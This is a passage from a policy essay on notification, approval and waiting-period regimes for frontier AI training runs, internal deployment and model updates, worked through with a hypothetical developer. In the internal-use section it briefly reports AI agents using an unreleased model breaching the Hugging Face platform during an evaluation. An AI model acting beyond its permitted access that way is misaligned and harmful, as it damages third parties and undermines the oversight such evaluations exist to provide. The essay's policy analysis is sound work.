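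The order also covered data centres with a theoretical capacity of more than 10^20 operations a second. Rowan's 100,000 chips come to exactly that figure, so one more chip would have put the cluster over the threshold.

The order required notice but no waiting period, and it gave the Commerce Department no power to stop a training run. According to *Certified Safe*, no model had passed 10^26 operations by the summer of 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The duty therefore left little public evidence about whether such reports help.

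### From notice to permission

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, written before the repeal, Belfield (2024) treated the American duty as a first step. Companies would begin by telling the government about planned training runs. As models became more capable, regulators could ask for a written case that a run was acceptably safe, including the developer's forecasts, security arrangements and testing plans. Eventually, each run might need regulators' approval, as rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments do.

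Belfield mainly argues that people often discover what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. By then, a dangerous model could have done harm or been stolen. He also expects the burden of giving notice to be small, since few companies can afford frontier runs and each would start only one or two a year. Developers now release models more often than that, but several releases can come from one large run.

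*Certified Safe* sets out a full approval regime, modelled on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new aircraft. Before training, Rowan would have to submit the model's design, training data and a timetable, and describe its safety measures and data centre security. It would also have to forecast the model's test scores at several checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model.

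The regulator would then compare the forecasts with the results during the run. If the model did much better than expected, Rowan would have to revise its forecasts and might have to tighten security. In an extreme case, such as a model that matched the best in the world a third of the way through training, the regulator could order a pause. Rowan's run would be a third complete around 20 September. Meanwhile, Rowan and the regulator would agree on the tests the model had to pass before release, so that settling them would not delay the launch.

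The checkpoints are the best part of the plan because they let the regulator act while the run is still going. If a forecast made in August turns out badly wrong in September, the regulator learns that the developer doesn't understand what it is building, though a forecast can't show that a model will be safe.

### What is there to review before training?

The main objection to approval before training is that the authority would have little to judge. Erben and colleagues concede that information from this stage may be of limited value for assessing risk, and *Certified Safe* itself warns that new abilities can appear suddenly during training. In August, a regulator would therefore mostly be reviewing Rowan's security and its testing plans. Both are worth checking, but a standing security rule could cover much of this without a separate wait for every training run.

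An early notice would still help the authority prepare. If the authority needs four weeks to assemble a team and set up equipment, it must learn about a model at least four weeks before testing is due to begin. For an agency as small as CAISI, the expected completion date could be the most useful information in the notice.

Developers may also change their plans after giving notice. They may use different data, add chips or restart a run that is going badly, whereas merging companies usually have a signed agreement when they file. The EU avoids most of this problem because its notice contains little beyond an estimate of computing power. If training or internal use required approval, regulators would have to decide which changes needed new permission, as they would for late changes before a release.

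A waiting period would make the timing even harder. Suppose Rowan had to give notice and then wait 30 days, but finalized its plan only three weeks before the chips were ready. The chips would sit idle for nine days. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $43 million, or 16% of the computing cost of the whole run. Rowan could use the chips for other work or file earlier, but an earlier plan would be more likely to change.

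The last objection is that a notice could leak a developer's secrets. An application under *Certified Safe* would contain the model's full design, its training data and the timetable, which is almost everything a competitor would want. A leaked EU notice would reveal little more than the size of the run. Erben and colleagues prefer estimates based on the number of chips and hours partly because developers regard these as less sensitive than the design. Regulators could classify the most sensitive files, as Pistillo and Stix suggest for reports of dangerous abilities, but it is safest not to collect details that nobody will use.

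Pistillo and Stix propose that a developer's own test results should trigger notice. Government and industry would agree in advance on early signs that a model is approaching a dangerous ability, and developers would report each sign when they first saw it. In 2024, companies often shared such information only at launch or later. OpenAI, for example, published its safety report on GPT-4o almost three months after releasing the model.

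This approach gives the authority better evidence than a computing estimate does and still leaves it time to act before release. But a developer that doesn't look for an ability has nothing to report. A sensible law would probably combine the two approaches by requiring a short notice before a large run, followed by reports on specified tests at fixed points during training.

### Internal use

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model in its own work before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Staff might use the model to write software, run experiments or help build the next model. In July 2026, AI agents using an unreleased OpenAI model breached the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal OpenAI evaluation. A review before release would have come too late to prevent the breach.

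Most of the rules and bills that would make developers show a model to the government tie that requirement to the model's release. Trump's voluntary order covers access before a developer shares a model with trusted partners, so a company could use the model internally for months without being late. The Gottheimer-Lawler and Warner bills set their deadlines by counting back from release.

Representative Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act might not cover this kind of incident either, although he introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill applies to systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.

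The EU's AI Act covers some internal use. It imposes duties on companies that place a model on the market, and its definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. But the European Commission treats a model's life as starting with the main training run and expects the developer to manage its risks from then on. Rowan would therefore already have duties while its staff were using a model it meant to sell in Europe. A company that kept a model entirely to itself could argue that the Act did not apply.

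California's SB 53 requires a large developer's safety framework to cover catastrophic risks from using its own models internally. The developer must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of those risks. The law does not require a waiting period before internal use.

A waiting period for internal use would be hard to design, because a developer can't find out what a model does without running it. Congress could exempt testing, but exempting all tests would miss incidents that start during a test. A better exemption would cover only tests that met a containment standard. The developer would then have to give notice before it ran the model outside those conditions or let staff use it for ordinary work. A wait would follow only if the tests had found a serious danger.

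Any such rule would also be difficult to enforce because, unlike with a public launch, outsiders may never learn that a company's engineers have started using a new model. *Certified Safe* lists secret internal deployment among the main obstacles to its own plan. Whistleblower protection therefore matters more here than for a release. Representative Obernolte's AI Whistleblower Protection Act went to a House committee in May 2025, but according to Broadband Breakfast, the committee had not taken it up for amendment and a vote by late November 2026.

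### Updates

Developers keep changing a model after they have given notice. The European Commission's guidelines count everything a developer does to a model after the start of its main training run as part of the same model's life. Rowan would therefore notify the Commission once, even if it released six improved versions over the following year. It would have to keep assessing the risks and updating its documents. A developer must notify the Commission again only if the Commission has accepted its argument that the model poses no systemic risk and the facts behind that decision then change substantially.

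Requiring only one notice per model saves paperwork, but that notice may contain little information about the version customers are using a year later. Requiring a new notice for every additional 10^25 FLOP would not solve this, because later training can greatly improve a model with comparatively little computing power. Quarterly reports, which the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, would be easy to plan for but could arrive weeks after an important change.

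Test results would make a better trigger, as long as the rule compares each version with the last one the developer reported. Suppose Rowan must give notice when its model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks rises by ten percentage points. Rowan reports a model that succeeds 30% of the time, then makes five updates that each add four points. If the rule compares each version with the one just before it, Rowan never has to give notice, even though the model reaches 50%. Comparing each version with the last reported one would require notice at the third update, when the rate reaches 42%.

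### Developers and countries outside the rule

A developer can avoid a threshold of 10^26 FLOP by stopping at 9.9 × 10^25, which is only 1% less training compute. Some merging companies similarly seem to keep their prices just under the filing threshold. A developer could also build on a model someone else has trained, or not report a run.

Erben and colleagues suggest several ways to find hidden training runs. Cloud companies could check the identity of customers who rent very large numbers of chips. Regulators could keep a list of large computing clusters and investigate models that perform suspiciously well for their reported computing power. Belfield describes a proposal to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an unreported run. Most of these methods would need new legal powers or agreements between countries, because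 developers can train models almost anywhere.

The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who offers a model in the EU, wherever they are based, so an American company has to report a training run in Texas if it plans to sell the model in France. The Act gives the Commission no comparable power over a foreign company that never supplies a model to Europe.

Belfield would use access to chips to get other countries to join. An international agency would certify each country's rules, and only certified countries could import the most advanced chips. He thinks this could work because many steps in the AI chip supply chain depend on one to three companies, fewer than make any of the goods that nuclear export controls cover. He accepts that building such institutions could take decades. The plan would also be much less effective if developers could make dangerous models without enormous numbers of advanced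 chips.

Until something like this exists, a waiting period in one country favors developers elsewhere. Suppose Rowan is 90 days ahead of a foreign competitor and has to pause for 30 days before training. If its preparations are already complete, it loses a third of its lead, and a second 30-day pause before release would take another third. Whether that makes the world less safe depends on how careful the competitor is and on what the authority does with the time.

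Rowan would lose almost none of its lead if it only had to submit a short notice, with no waiting period, so foreign competition is a weak argument against requiring one. Making Rowan wait before training is harder to justify, because the authority would have so little to examine during the pause.
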